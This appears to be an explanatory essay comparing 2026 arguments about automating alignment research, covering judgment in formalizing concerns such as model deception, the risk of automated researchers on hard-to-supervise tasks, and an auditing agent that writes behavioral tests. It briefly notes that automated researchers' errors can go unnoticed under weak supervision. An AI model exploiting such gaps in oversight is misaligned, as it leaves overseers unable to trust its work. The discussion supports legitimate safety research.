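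*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the bottleneck comes before experiments begin, in turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. Training an SAE to a given specification is technical execution, which Africa expects AI to take over almost entirely. Working out what a feature represents is more open-ended. Defining deception precisely enough to test for it requires judging whether the definition captures the original concern. In March 2026, Africa doubted that AI could replace people in making such judgments within 18 months. Africa therefore recommends funding researchers with good judgment rather than more capacity to carry out experiments, but acknowledges that there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI can formalize such problems.

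*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, in Chen and colleagues' summary, that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks partly for this reason, and they caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Another version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

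The two positions overlap, because designing a good metric is a large part of what Africa means by making a concern precise. Both imply that extra agent hours will achieve little on a problem that lacks a trustworthy measure of success. They disagree more about how much of alignment research can have such a measure.

The experiments so far do not settle this. Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when given human ideas, which is evidence that agents don't need expert guidance to choose a method. But people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, so the experiment did not test whether agents can decide what to measure.

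Agents can already do part of that work. One of Anthropic's 2025 auditing agents wrote tests for behaviors that a person had described, and 88 percent of its runs distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The reading-group summary lists recurring weaknesses in the tests, including unrealistic prompts and too-small samples. A harder experiment would give people and agents the same vague concern and have each group design a metric. Other agents would then optimize for each metric, and experts who had seen neither metric would judge which led to more useful results.
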